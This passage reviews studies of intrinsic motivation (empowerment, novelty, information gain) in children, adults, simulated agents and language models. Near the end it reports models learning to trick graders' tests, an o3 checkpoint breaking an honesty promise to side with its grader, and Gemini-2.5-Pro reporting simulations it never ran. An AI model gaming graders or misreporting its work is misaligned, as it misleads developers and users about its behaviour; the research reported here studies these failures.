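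People may still look for outcomes they can control, and this may lead them to useful causal knowledge. The objections above do not refute this weaker claim, and experiments can test it.

### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turn one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot:

| Machine | Name in the study | Size of the star it makes | Empowerment from choosing a slot |
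|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Purely controllable | Always the same | 0 bits |
| Matching | Controllable and variable | The same as the slot | 1.58 bits |
| Random | Purely variable | Random | 0 bits |

The machine called "purely controllable" is predictable but gives its user no control, because every slot has the same result. The study can therefore separate a preference for empowerment from a preference for predictability or variety. It can't show whether people prefer more empowerment to less, because only one machine offers any. Yiu and colleagues explain empowerment by comparing a dimmer dial with a two-way light switch, but none of their machines resembles the switch.

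Participants watched each slot produce three stars, and all the results stayed on the screen. They then had to make new things. For the first task, each machine gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make a star smaller than any they had seen. Later they made hats of three sizes, and light bulbs that varied in brightness. The percentages who chose a suitable slot were:

| Task | Children | Adults | Guessing |
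|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star | 46 | 81 | 33 |
| Nine hats of given sizes (average) | 56 | 87 | 22 |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 72 | 77 | 42 |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made medium stars | 58 | 70 | 8 |
| Dim bulb | 48 | 69 | 17 |

Both groups did better than chance on every task and could extend a rule about size to brightness. But these tasks provide little evidence about motives, because anyone who wanted to make a small hat had a practical reason to use the matching machine, whether or not they enjoyed control.

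The final questions come closer to testing a motive. When asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 49 per cent of children and 75 per cent of adults chose the matching machine, while only 20 per cent of children and 7 per cent of adults chose the random one. (The paper prints the last figure as 66.7 per cent, which must be a misprint for 6.67.) When asked which they would keep to play with, 59 per cent of adults but only 31 per cent of children chose the matching machine. The children's choices for play did not differ significantly from an even three-way split, and both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

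An intrinsic drive should matter most in play, because players aren't trying to make a product. The adults' answers fit a drive for empowerment, but the children's don't, even though the theory is mainly about children. The children may have answered carelessly, or some may have liked surprises while others liked control.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out two machines themselves. On one, the slot controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 46 per cent of children and 63 per cent of adults chose the right one of eight slots. For an extra-bright star, the figures were 42 and 70 per cent. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled size.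 For brighter things, 71 and 88 per cent chose the one that controlled brightness.

Both machines give 1.58 bits of empowerment, so a drive for empowerment alone would not favour either one. Participants chose based on which feature they needed to control. The study shows that children can tell a feature they control from one that varies by chance, an important part of causal learning, but not that they seek control for its own sake.

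### Exploring without instructions

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let people play a simplified version of the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They analysed 26 children aged at least eight and 24 adults. The players saw what the buttons did, but nobody gave them an aim or showed them a score. The researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record:

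- Entropy measured how varied the player's states were, where a state included the inventory and the object in front of the player.
- Information gain was worth ln(1 + N) − ln N for the Nth try of an action in a state, or 0.69 for the first try and 0.10 for the tenth. The researchers averaged it over the player's moves.
- Empowerment was the channel capacity of each state, calculated one move ahead from the results the player had seen, and then added up over all states.

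Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that explorers should look for variety first and control later. Adults explored better than agents trained on either of two intrinsic rewards, even though the agents had a million steps of practice.

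The comparison favours entropy and empowerment because each new tool in the inventory creates new states, so a player who makes progress tends to raise both, whatever the player wants. The information measure is an average that falls as a player repeats useful actions. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that a player can also keep it high by trying pointless actions in many places. The correlations therefore show which measures rise with success in this game, but not what motivated the players.

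*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) instead analysed individual choices, using 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 others, such as lava from fire and earth. An element's empowerment was the number of different elements it could help to make, which was 83 for "human" and one for "alien".

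This count of possibilities is not a channel capacity, but both rank "human" and "alien" in the same order. If a player owned every element, choosing a partner for "human" could have 84 results, including nothing, which gives a capacity of 6.4 bits. "Alien" would have two possible results, which gives 1 bit.

Players do not know the hidden recipes, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate which combinations would work and what they would make. They compared each choice with a random alternative available to the player. Estimated empowerment predicted choices better (regression coefficient 0.38) than uncertainty (0.22), which favoured elements the player had seldom used. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering an element with many uses.

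Some of this effect may come from players wanting their combinations to work, since a failed combination produces nothing to build on. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment calculated from the true recipes still predicted choices, but with a coefficient of just 0.08. Players who wanted a large collection would also have reason to make useful elements first, so the result does not prove that players valued control for its own sake.

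The most informative test removed the players' prior knowledge. When the elements had ordinary names and pictures, 97 people again favoured empowering combinations, with a coefficient of 0.30. Another 98 people played with the same hidden recipes, but with scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Fold" and "Vode". The effect of empowerment disappeared in this group, while uncertainty predicted choices equally well in both versions (0.09). People can seek empowering elements only if they have some idea which ones those are.

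Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, added a test of what people had learned. About 40 adults combined coloured objects to discover a rule and then predicted the results of 12 new combinations. Empowerment, information gain and entropy all predicted which combinations people tried, but only empowerment predicted how well they did on the test. An increase of one standard deviation in empowerment raised the odds of a right answer by 41 per cent. However, the three measures together did not significantly improve predictions of test scores.

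In a second experiment, 40 adults had to find out which features of an object set off a detector. An object with all the right features set it off 80 per cent of the time, and any other object 20 per cent. This time information gain also predicted accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in information gain raised the odds of a right answer by 66 per cent, compared with 110 per cent for empowerment. Dai and Gopnik had changed the formula for information gain as well as the task. In the first experiment they counted how rarely a person had tried something, while in the second they calculated how much each result reduced uncertainty about the rule. Information gain may have predicted accuracy better in the second experiment because it was measured properly.

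### People who kept changing the channel

None of these games contained a noisy television. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built one into a maze of 58 images and three goals. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three disks. Six images formed a path to a goal, and a wrong choice on the path led to one of two traps. The noisy television was a group of 50 images. One disk on the path's fourth image led to a random image in this group. From there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image in the group.

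The 57 people in the analysis had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the goals paid two, three and four Swiss francs, but the maze almost always led to the same one, whose value differed between participants. Those who had found the two-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, unlike those who had found the four-franc goal.

The two-franc group kept exploring the random images and did not search less over the last four rounds. Some people in the four-franc group also kept returning to the random images, but less often. They were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path correctly.

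Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four versions of a reinforcement learner to these choices. Three versions each had one added reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. Novelty best explained the choices of most participants, with information gain second. The novelty model predicted more than 40 per cent of individual moves in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent by chance. After 100 visits to the random region, a person has seen each of its images only twice on average, so going there still rewards a novelty seeker, whereas an agent seeking information gain gets little reward there once it has learned that the transitions are random.

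The region may also have attracted people because it looked like a good place to find the missing goals. It contained most of the images a participant had not yet seen, so someone searching for four francs would behave like someone seeking novelty. That does not explain why people who had already found four francs went there, though they were also the least drawn to the region.

The models did not include empowerment, but the maze allows a rough test of it. On the path, three disks usually have three different, certain results, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. In the random region, two of the disks do the same thing, so a person can choose only between leaving and staying, which gives 1 bit. Someone who knew the maze and sought one-step empowerment would avoid the random images, so the people who kept going back to them were following some other drive.

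### When an agent has to estimate its own empowerment

*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compares six intrinsic rewards in 135 classes of maze, using simulated agents with the same memory and planning ability that differ only in what they seek. Information gain was generally best for discovering all the states and for learning an accurate model. Novelty was best for visiting all states equally often. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures, and mixtures also did well at finding rewards hidden in the mazes.

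Agents that sought empowerment explored badly. Gruaz and colleagues call their version "naive" because each agent calculates its empowerment from what it has learned so far. In a maze with 100 states, the estimated probability that action a leads from s to s′ is

p(s′ | s, a) = (times a led to s′ + 1/100) / (times the agent tried a + 1)

In a state the agent has never visited, every action has the same estimated results, so the estimated empowerment is 0. In a state where four actions lead to four different places, the estimate is 0.92 bits after the agent has tried each action once and 1.79 bits after ten tries, approaching the true value of 2. Familiar places therefore look better the longer the agent stays, while unknown places look worthless. Agents given a perfect model and the same reward went to the room with the most exits.

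In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) found the same problem in a small grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. An agent that added the two rewards explored most of the grid and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

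The empowerment agent looked only one move ahead, which gave it another reason to stay. It could turn left, turn right or step forward. Even when it faced a wall, these three moves had different results, so its true empowerment was 1.58 bits almost everywhere except on ice and lava.

Mantiuk and colleagues also trained an agent that learned its own description of the world from images, then tested how well it could pursue rewards in new layouts. Novelty and information gain had prepared it better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for unpredictable ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment were usually at least as good as either alone.

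### Choosing what to represent

All these agents sought something in their surroundings. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply the idea of empowerment to an agent's own model. In their definition, the agent's "actions" are edits to the model, such as adding or removing a concept, and the "results" are the models it can have later:

representational empowerment = max over p(u) of I(U; Z′ | z)

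Here u is a sequence of edits, z is the current model and a library of reusable parts, and Z′ is the later model and library. Because the model is now part of the state, learning can directly change this kind of empowerment, which removes one difficulty with Gopnik's argument.

Under the bare definition, useless flexibility would score highly. An agent that could add or remove ten irrelevant facts at will could reach 2¹⁰ different models and would score 10 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore measure each model by the goals the agent can achieve with it. If none of the ten facts affects any goal, the score is zero.

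In one study, 70 people played a game with flasks that differed in temperature, colour and weight. On every step, they chose a coarse, medium or fine scale for their measurements, then changed one property of a flask to see what else would change. Finer scales distinguished more values but were noisier. Later, they had to produce particular results, such as setting a flask's weight to level 3.

People chose the medium scale, which representational empowerment favoured in this game, in 43 per cent of decisions, compared with 38 per cent for fine and 19 per cent for coarse. The medium scale's share rose from 35 to 46 per cent over the four tasks. People who used it more also achieved more goals, though the correlation was only 0.24. In a statistical comparison, representational empowerment best predicted which scale people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property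 they changed.

Simulated agents allowed a causal test, because the researchers could set what each agent sought. They scored the agents by F1, which is 1 if an agent finds every causal link and invents none. These are the scores on new tasks when the medium scale was the most reliable:

| How the agent chose its scale | How the agent chose what to change | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
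| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.43 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.12 |

Choosing a good scale mattered more than choosing good experiments. Ordinary empowerment chose scales badly because it always selected the finest one, which offers the most distinguishable states. The comparison with information gain is less fair, since only representational empowerment accounted for the goals. A measure of information about goal-relevant facts might have done just as well.

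In a last experiment, a language model proposed concepts and operations for two kinds of grid world, and the agent kept those that made new goals reachable. It then succeeded in 47 and 48 per cent of unfamiliar tasks in the two worlds, compared with 3 and 6 per cent for a version that kept every reliable proposal. But the selection works only as well as the goals used to test each concept. In one world, the agent nearly always failed to place objects next to one another because none of its practice goals had involved a relation between two objects.

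### Why the studies disagree

The tasks differ in whether exploring can bring more control. In Crafter and Little Alchemy, a tool or a useful element permanently increases what a player can do. In the maze with the random images, people gain no new abilities, so a drive for empowerment gives them little reason to explore. The shape of a maze also affects how well a drive works. Gruaz and colleagues found that novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states arranged in a line but among the worst when the states branched like a tree. An earlier experiment that identified novelty as the main human drive used a maze much like the line.

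How far ahead empowerment is calculated also matters. Lidayan and colleagues and Mantiuk and colleagues calculated it one move ahead, for players and for the agent in the grid with ice and lava. This works tolerably in Crafter, where most actions that change an object or the inventory do so at once, but it gives almost every safe square of the grid the same value. The count used by Brändle and colleagues has a longer horizon, because it includes what the player could make from an element later.

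Learners also seem to need different drives at different stages. Empowerment predicted choices in Little Alchemy only when people recognised the elements, and it guided simulated agents to good places only after they had learned the maze. This agrees with the view of Salge and colleagues that empowerment helps an agent that already knows what its actions do. Novelty and information gain are useful earlier, while the agent is still learning what its actions do. In Crafter, empowerment rose steadily after entropy had levelled off, which fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence because of how the researchers calculated empowerment.

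The studies also use the same names for different quantities. Suppose an agent that knows a coin is fair tosses it for the hundred-and-first time. These are three versions of its information gain, in nats:

| What the formula measures | Where researchers used it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the logarithm of a count | Lidayan and colleagues | 0.01 |
| Change in beliefs about how the world works | Modirshanechi and colleagues; Gruaz and colleagues | 0 |
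| Change in beliefs about the hidden state | Mantiuk and colleagues, for the agent that learned from images | 0.69 |

Only the last version keeps rewarding the agent for tossing the coin. This helps explain why the agent that learned from images fixated on randomly moving walls.

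## How well do language models learn from the results of their own actions?

The simulated agents in these comparisons explored because programmers gave them a drive to do so. A language model has no such drive built in, but it can learn from results in two ways. During a conversation, each action and its result are added to the text the model reads before it acts again, while its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay fixed. During training, rewards change the weights, so the model keeps what it has learned after the conversation ends.

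Within a conversation, a model can gather poor evidence, update its beliefs badly, or act against its own conclusions. In tests from 2026, most failures came from how models gathered and analysed evidence. Recent models that could reason in writing or run code had little trouble applying Bayes' rule.

### Updating on known odds

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tests how language models update their beliefs, using an invented science. A model must work out which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belongs to. It gets a prior and the probability of every measurement for each class. It then chooses six experiments, one after another, and states its posterior after each result.

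The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each answer with the exact posterior for the same results. In the earlier choice between a working button and a dead one, seven rewards in ten presses gave the working button a probability of 0.69. An answer of 0.5 diverges from this by 0.11 bits, and an answer of 0.9 by 0.23 bits. The measure therefore penalises a model more for nearly ruling out a plausible hypothesis than for not updating at all. The researchers also ran a separate Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments, to show how much a model's errors hindered its search for the right class.

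Without written reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and two versions of Gemma 4) diverged from Bayes' rule within a few experiments. They ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than the Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models followed Bayes' rule almost exactly, apart from arithmetic errors, and Gemma-4-31B-it matched the Bayesian agent throughout.

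In a harder version of the task, no formula gives the probability of a measurement, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it reported the results of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

These results show that models can do the calculation when they are told how probable each result is under each hypothesis. An agent with an unfamiliar button also has to learn those probabilities. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on the game of twenty questions, where these probabilities aren't given, and compared each model's beliefs with its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped here too, but only Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent for as many as ten questions.

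A model's beliefs can also change from one conversation to the next. When the researchers asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other, for example with probabilities that added up to more than 1. Within a single conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B-it in one. An agent that works across several conversations may therefore need a written record of its beliefs.

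### Stopping the search too early

Choosing what to try is harder for models than updating on known odds. In January, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of tries at three kinds of search:

- In HillSearch, the model names a point between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones.
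- In TreeSearch, it follows branches with hidden rewards. Some branches start well and then stall, while others start badly and end with the highest rewards.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, and the other conditions give no clue to it.

The score is the best single result the model finds, as a share of the maximum. A bad try therefore costs nothing except the try itself. These are average scores with 48 tries, over at least 40 runs:

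| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple program for HillSearch spends 80 per cent of its tries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. In one failed run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spent its first six tries exploring and the other 42 near low peaks. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini, and extra tries improved the models' scores much less than the programs'. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. But the researchers told the models to find the best result and how many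 tries they had.

Splitting the 48 tries into four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94. It also raised GPT-5 mini's score on HillSearch from 0.77 to 0.91, but did not improve GPT-5's score on MaxSatSearch. Splitting helps an agent that gets stuck, but not one that already searches as well as possible, because a single run could make the same tries. For example, if a model finds the best solution in 20 per cent of full-length runs and 14 per cent of half-length runs, at least one of two half-length runs will find it 1 − 0.86² = 26 per cent of the time.

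Replacing the conversation so far with a summary also helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this way. With six summaries, its score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries identified stretches of the curve that the model had not explored, so it did not decide where to look entirely on its own.

### When names replace evidence

Sometimes a model settles on an action because of its name. In August, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Helpful names matched this order, and misleading ones swapped the names of the best and worst options. In one version of the task the options were clothes to recommend to a user. This table shows how much reward the models lost there, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing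 the worst:

| Names | Qwen3-32B: helpful / misleading | OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct: helpful / misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: helpful / misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, such as "Highest" | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Names that general knowledge can rank | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
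| Random letters and digits | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

An agent that tried each option once and then kept to the best would score 0.15 over ten turns. Good names let the models skip this exploration and do better. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn. Each option's reward was fixed in these runs, so trying the other two options once each would have shown that both were better.

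Names can be useful evidence, and people rely on them too. Players of Little Alchemy favoured empowering elements only when the elements had familiar names. The models' mistake was to keep trusting the names without testing them. Warning the models that names might mislead usually reduced the loss when the names were misleading but increased it when they were helpful.

The sign of the rewards also mattered, as Qwen and OLMo explored much more when the rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75 without changing the differences between the options, so a learner that only compares averages would behave the same way in both cases. Austin and colleagues suggest that models expect rewards on a certain scale because of how people usually write about rewards. They ran each condition only ten times, so the individual figures are rough.

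### Buying experiments

In all these tasks, the result of each attempt shows directly how good the action was. Working out what causes an outcome also requires the right comparison. Suppose raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, each unit of Z raises Y by 3, and X has no direct effect on Y. In an experiment that raises X by 1 and lets Z change, Y rises by 6. Changing X while holding Z fixed leaves Y unchanged, which shows that the direct effect is zero.

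*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models make such comparisons. An agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, and estimate the size of each effect. The agent can pay to observe cases without changing them, or pay more to run an experiment that fixes chosen variables at one set of values in half the cases and at another set in the rest. The researchers tested 13 models over 6,727 attempts.

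Claude Sonnet 4.6 named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when the researchers supplied experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in nine when the experiments let those variables change. When it had to design experiments itself, it usually did not hold the other variables fixed.

In problems where all effects were linear, Liu and colleagues traced 94.4 per cent of the errors they could classify to missing or inadequate experiments. The share is much lower if the agents' observations also count as evidence. Every common cause is visible in these problems, so a statistical adjustment for the other variables can recover the direct effects from observations. When the researchers made this adjustment on the agents' own data, the share of errors due to missing or inadequate evidence fell to 31 per cent. In 65 per cent of errors, the agent had enough data but had not drawn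 the right answer from it. These results mainly describe one model. In a breakdown of the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 and the next model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made 134.

Some newer models did much better. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told how to experiment, and found exactly the right causes in every problem. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but found exactly the right causes in only 60 and 53 per cent of problems, so holding variables fixed was not enough to succeed reliably.

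The researchers tried several remedies, mostly on linear problems:

- A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17 to 78 per cent. The agent tested more variables, but ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of attempts even at the largest budget.
- Four basic statistical tools brought a higher success rate at the smallest budget than the largest budget did without them.
- A limit on how many cases the agent could buy at once raised the success rate from 21 to 64 per cent. It also raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22 to 73 per cent.
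- A written five-step procedure led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt. Their success rates were 87, 73 and 40 per cent.

When effects could be curved, larger budgets led the agents to run more controlled experiments, with the median rising from 4 to 14. But even with the largest budget, the agents found the right causes in only 73 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent for a simple program on the same problems.

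### Knowing and doing

An agent that has learned the right thing may still fail to act on it. If it believes that pressing brings 0.7 rewards and waiting brings 0.5, but it waits, it gives up 0.2 by its own estimate. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define this loss as

R = max over a′ of E[g(s′) | a′] − E[g(s′) | a]

Here a is the action the agent takes, s′ is the state that follows, and g is how much the agent values that state. The averages run over the states the agent thinks it might be in.

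In work published in October, they measured this gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. The model saw the whole map before each move but none of its earlier moves, so the test separates acting from learning. The researchers trained decoders on the model's internal activity to read its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inferred its values from its moves. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

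The decoded beliefs became less precise during reasoning. The decoder identified the model's exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may reflect bad estimates of what the model valued. There is more direct evidence from three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then moved into it. These cases show that the fault exists, but not how common it is, especially in larger models that are learning from results.

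The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its next move. When the model gave its preferred move a probability below 0.7, adding a sentence in favour of its second choice always changed its preference. When the probability was 0.95 or more, the added sentence changed its preference 62.5 per cent of the time. A mistaken sentence early in the reasoning could therefore lead to a bad action.

### Putting an algorithm around the model

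Designers can also use a standard algorithm for exploration and have language models carry out its steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, April 2025) does this with posterior sampling. One model keeps a written summary of the information gathered so far and the remaining uncertainty. Another uses the summary to write one plausible account of the environment, such as a candidate for the hidden word in the game Wordle. A third chooses the actions that would be best if that account were true, and the first model then revises the summary.

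The agent explored much more effectively than existing designs in tasks that required careful exploration. In an environment with random results, the version built on GPT-4o kept losing reward at a constant rate, while the version built on o1-mini did about as well as the original algorithm. Performance fell in larger random environments because the models planned badly. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may plan better.

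*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* argues that designers should borrow more such structures from existing algorithms. There are too many ways to connect several models for designers to search them all, and an agent is easier to interpret when its parts have known functions.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, keep the beliefs outside the language model, in a program that assigns probabilities to several causal diagrams. The program asks the model whether changing one variable would change another. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, each answer multiplies the odds of a diagram that agrees with it, relative to one that disagrees, by 0.8/0.2 = 4. However, the model answers by reasoning and nobody runs the experiment, so asking again cannot correct a mistake that the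 model always makes. Their larger benchmark also provides weak evidence, because a system that always answered no would get a perfect score.

Such outside help may already be unnecessary for updating beliefs. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models did about as well when they handled all their beliefs themselves as when a program determined much of the calculation for them.

### Twins with the same rewards

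What a model learns within a conversation lasts only as long as the text is kept, but training changes the model itself. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tests whether control over rewards during training affects how fast a model learns later. The experiment follows the yoked design of the research on dogs and shocks. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's answers affect those rewards. Using identical copies removes a weakness of the animal experiments, which paired different individuals.

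The copies play a game with two turns and answer A or B at each. Before the experiment, Schulz trained the model to answer B and then A. During the first phase, the copy with control gets a reward with probability 0.9 after this sequence and 0.1 after any other, so its contingency is 0.8. Its yoked twin gets the same rewards as its partner whatever it answers, so its contingency is zero. Both lose 0.2 whenever they start with B, a penalty that represents the effort of pressing a panel.

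Each copy had 64 policy-gradient updates of eight games each. Every update also included practice on another game, which was the same for all copies. Across eight pairs, the copies with control produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The yoked copies produced it in 634, and mostly learned to avoid the penalty by starting with A.

Schulz then kept only the weights and trained each copy on a new game with different answer symbols. Separate runs rewarded each of the four possible sequences. Performance was the expected reward minus the expected cost, measured in points of 0.01. A copy's gain was its average performance during this training minus its performance at the start. The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their twins (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs.

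Practice could explain why the copies with control had an advantage on the previously rewarded sequence, but they also learned faster when the new game rewarded giving the same answer twice. On the two sequences that repeat an answer, they started behind the matched copies without control but were ahead after four updates. Both groups came close to the maximum after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

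The result replicated in eight new starting models, with an average advantage of 3.02 points, and in four starting models of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, with an average of 3.90 points. For the reverse of the original sequence, which all copies had kept practising in the other game, the advantage in the eight new models was only 0.61 points, and the interval included zero.

To find out whether control had helped one twin or its absence had harmed the other, Schulz added reference copies that practised the other game but learned from no rewards:

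| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the copies without rewards, so nearly all of the difference was a benefit of control. Among the dogs, however, the yoked animals did worse than those that had received no shocks.

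Control had also led the copies to practise different answers. Schulz trained further copies on these answers without the individual rewards, and they gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies. Most of the 3.81 points could therefore have come from practising those answers.

In Experiment 2, Schulz removed this difference by writing all the answers in advance for 16 new pairs, so both twins trained on identical sequences in the same order. Two of every eight games had the answer B and then A, and two of every eight brought a reward. One twin always received its rewards after that answer, while the other received them in games chosen without regard to the answers. Both then learned a new task with three turns and three options. The twin whose rewards had followed its answers gained 8.67 points more in the probability of a correct sequence (interval 7.71 to 9.45) and was ahead in every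 pair. This number is not comparable with the 4.02, because Schulz used a different task and measure and averaged the gain over only the first eight updates.

Neither copy in Experiment 2 chose its answers, so "control" here means only that rewards depended on those answers. Consistent rewards push the weights in the same direction at every update, while unrelated rewards push them in varying directions. Schulz leaves open whether this difference alone explains the benefit or whether the rewards must follow the answers. The copy with consistent rewards also began the new task 2.92 points ahead. Subtracting each copy's starting point removes this lead from the gain, but a higher start could still affect how quickly the probability rises.

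For the original pairs in Experiment 1, Schulz could predict the advantage of the copies with control from the weights before the new training began. The prediction combined each copy's starting answers with an estimate of how each training step would change those answers. Almost all of the predicted advantage disappeared when Schulz assumed that training steps affected both copies in a pair the same way. The copies with control therefore learned faster because each step changed their answers more effectively, which a test of their answers alone would not have revealed.

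These models are very small and play button games. Only part of their weights were trained, and they already knew the rewarded rule at the start. Schulz suggests that a grader whose scores depend partly on chance might slow later learning in large models too, but nobody has tested this.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Schulz's rewards followed a simple rule, but developers of large models often use a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. Training then teaches the model what raises the score. Suppose a model can fix a program properly, which passes the grader's tests 60 per cent of the time, or write code that only tricks the tests, which passes 90 per cent of the time. If it tricks the tests with probability p, the policy gradient pushes it towards doing so more often, by an amount proportional to

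p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.6)

This is positive for any p between 0 and 1. The model correctly learns how its actions affect the recorded reward, but the designers wanted working programs.

A model can learn such a trick without representing a grader. In July, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model also represents its grader and adapts to its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. In ordinary tests, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

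The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, a grader rewards completing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. The researchers used training documents because putting the claims in the prompt might have revealed that this was a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

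They used two checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | 24% | 9% |

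Both checkpoints broke the promise less often in the second row than in the first, the opposite of what a model that followed the leadership would do. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the first row, so it may already have assumed that graders reward completion.

The researchers also tested preferences about programming style on 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the size of the shift varied by task. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not just to documents in general.

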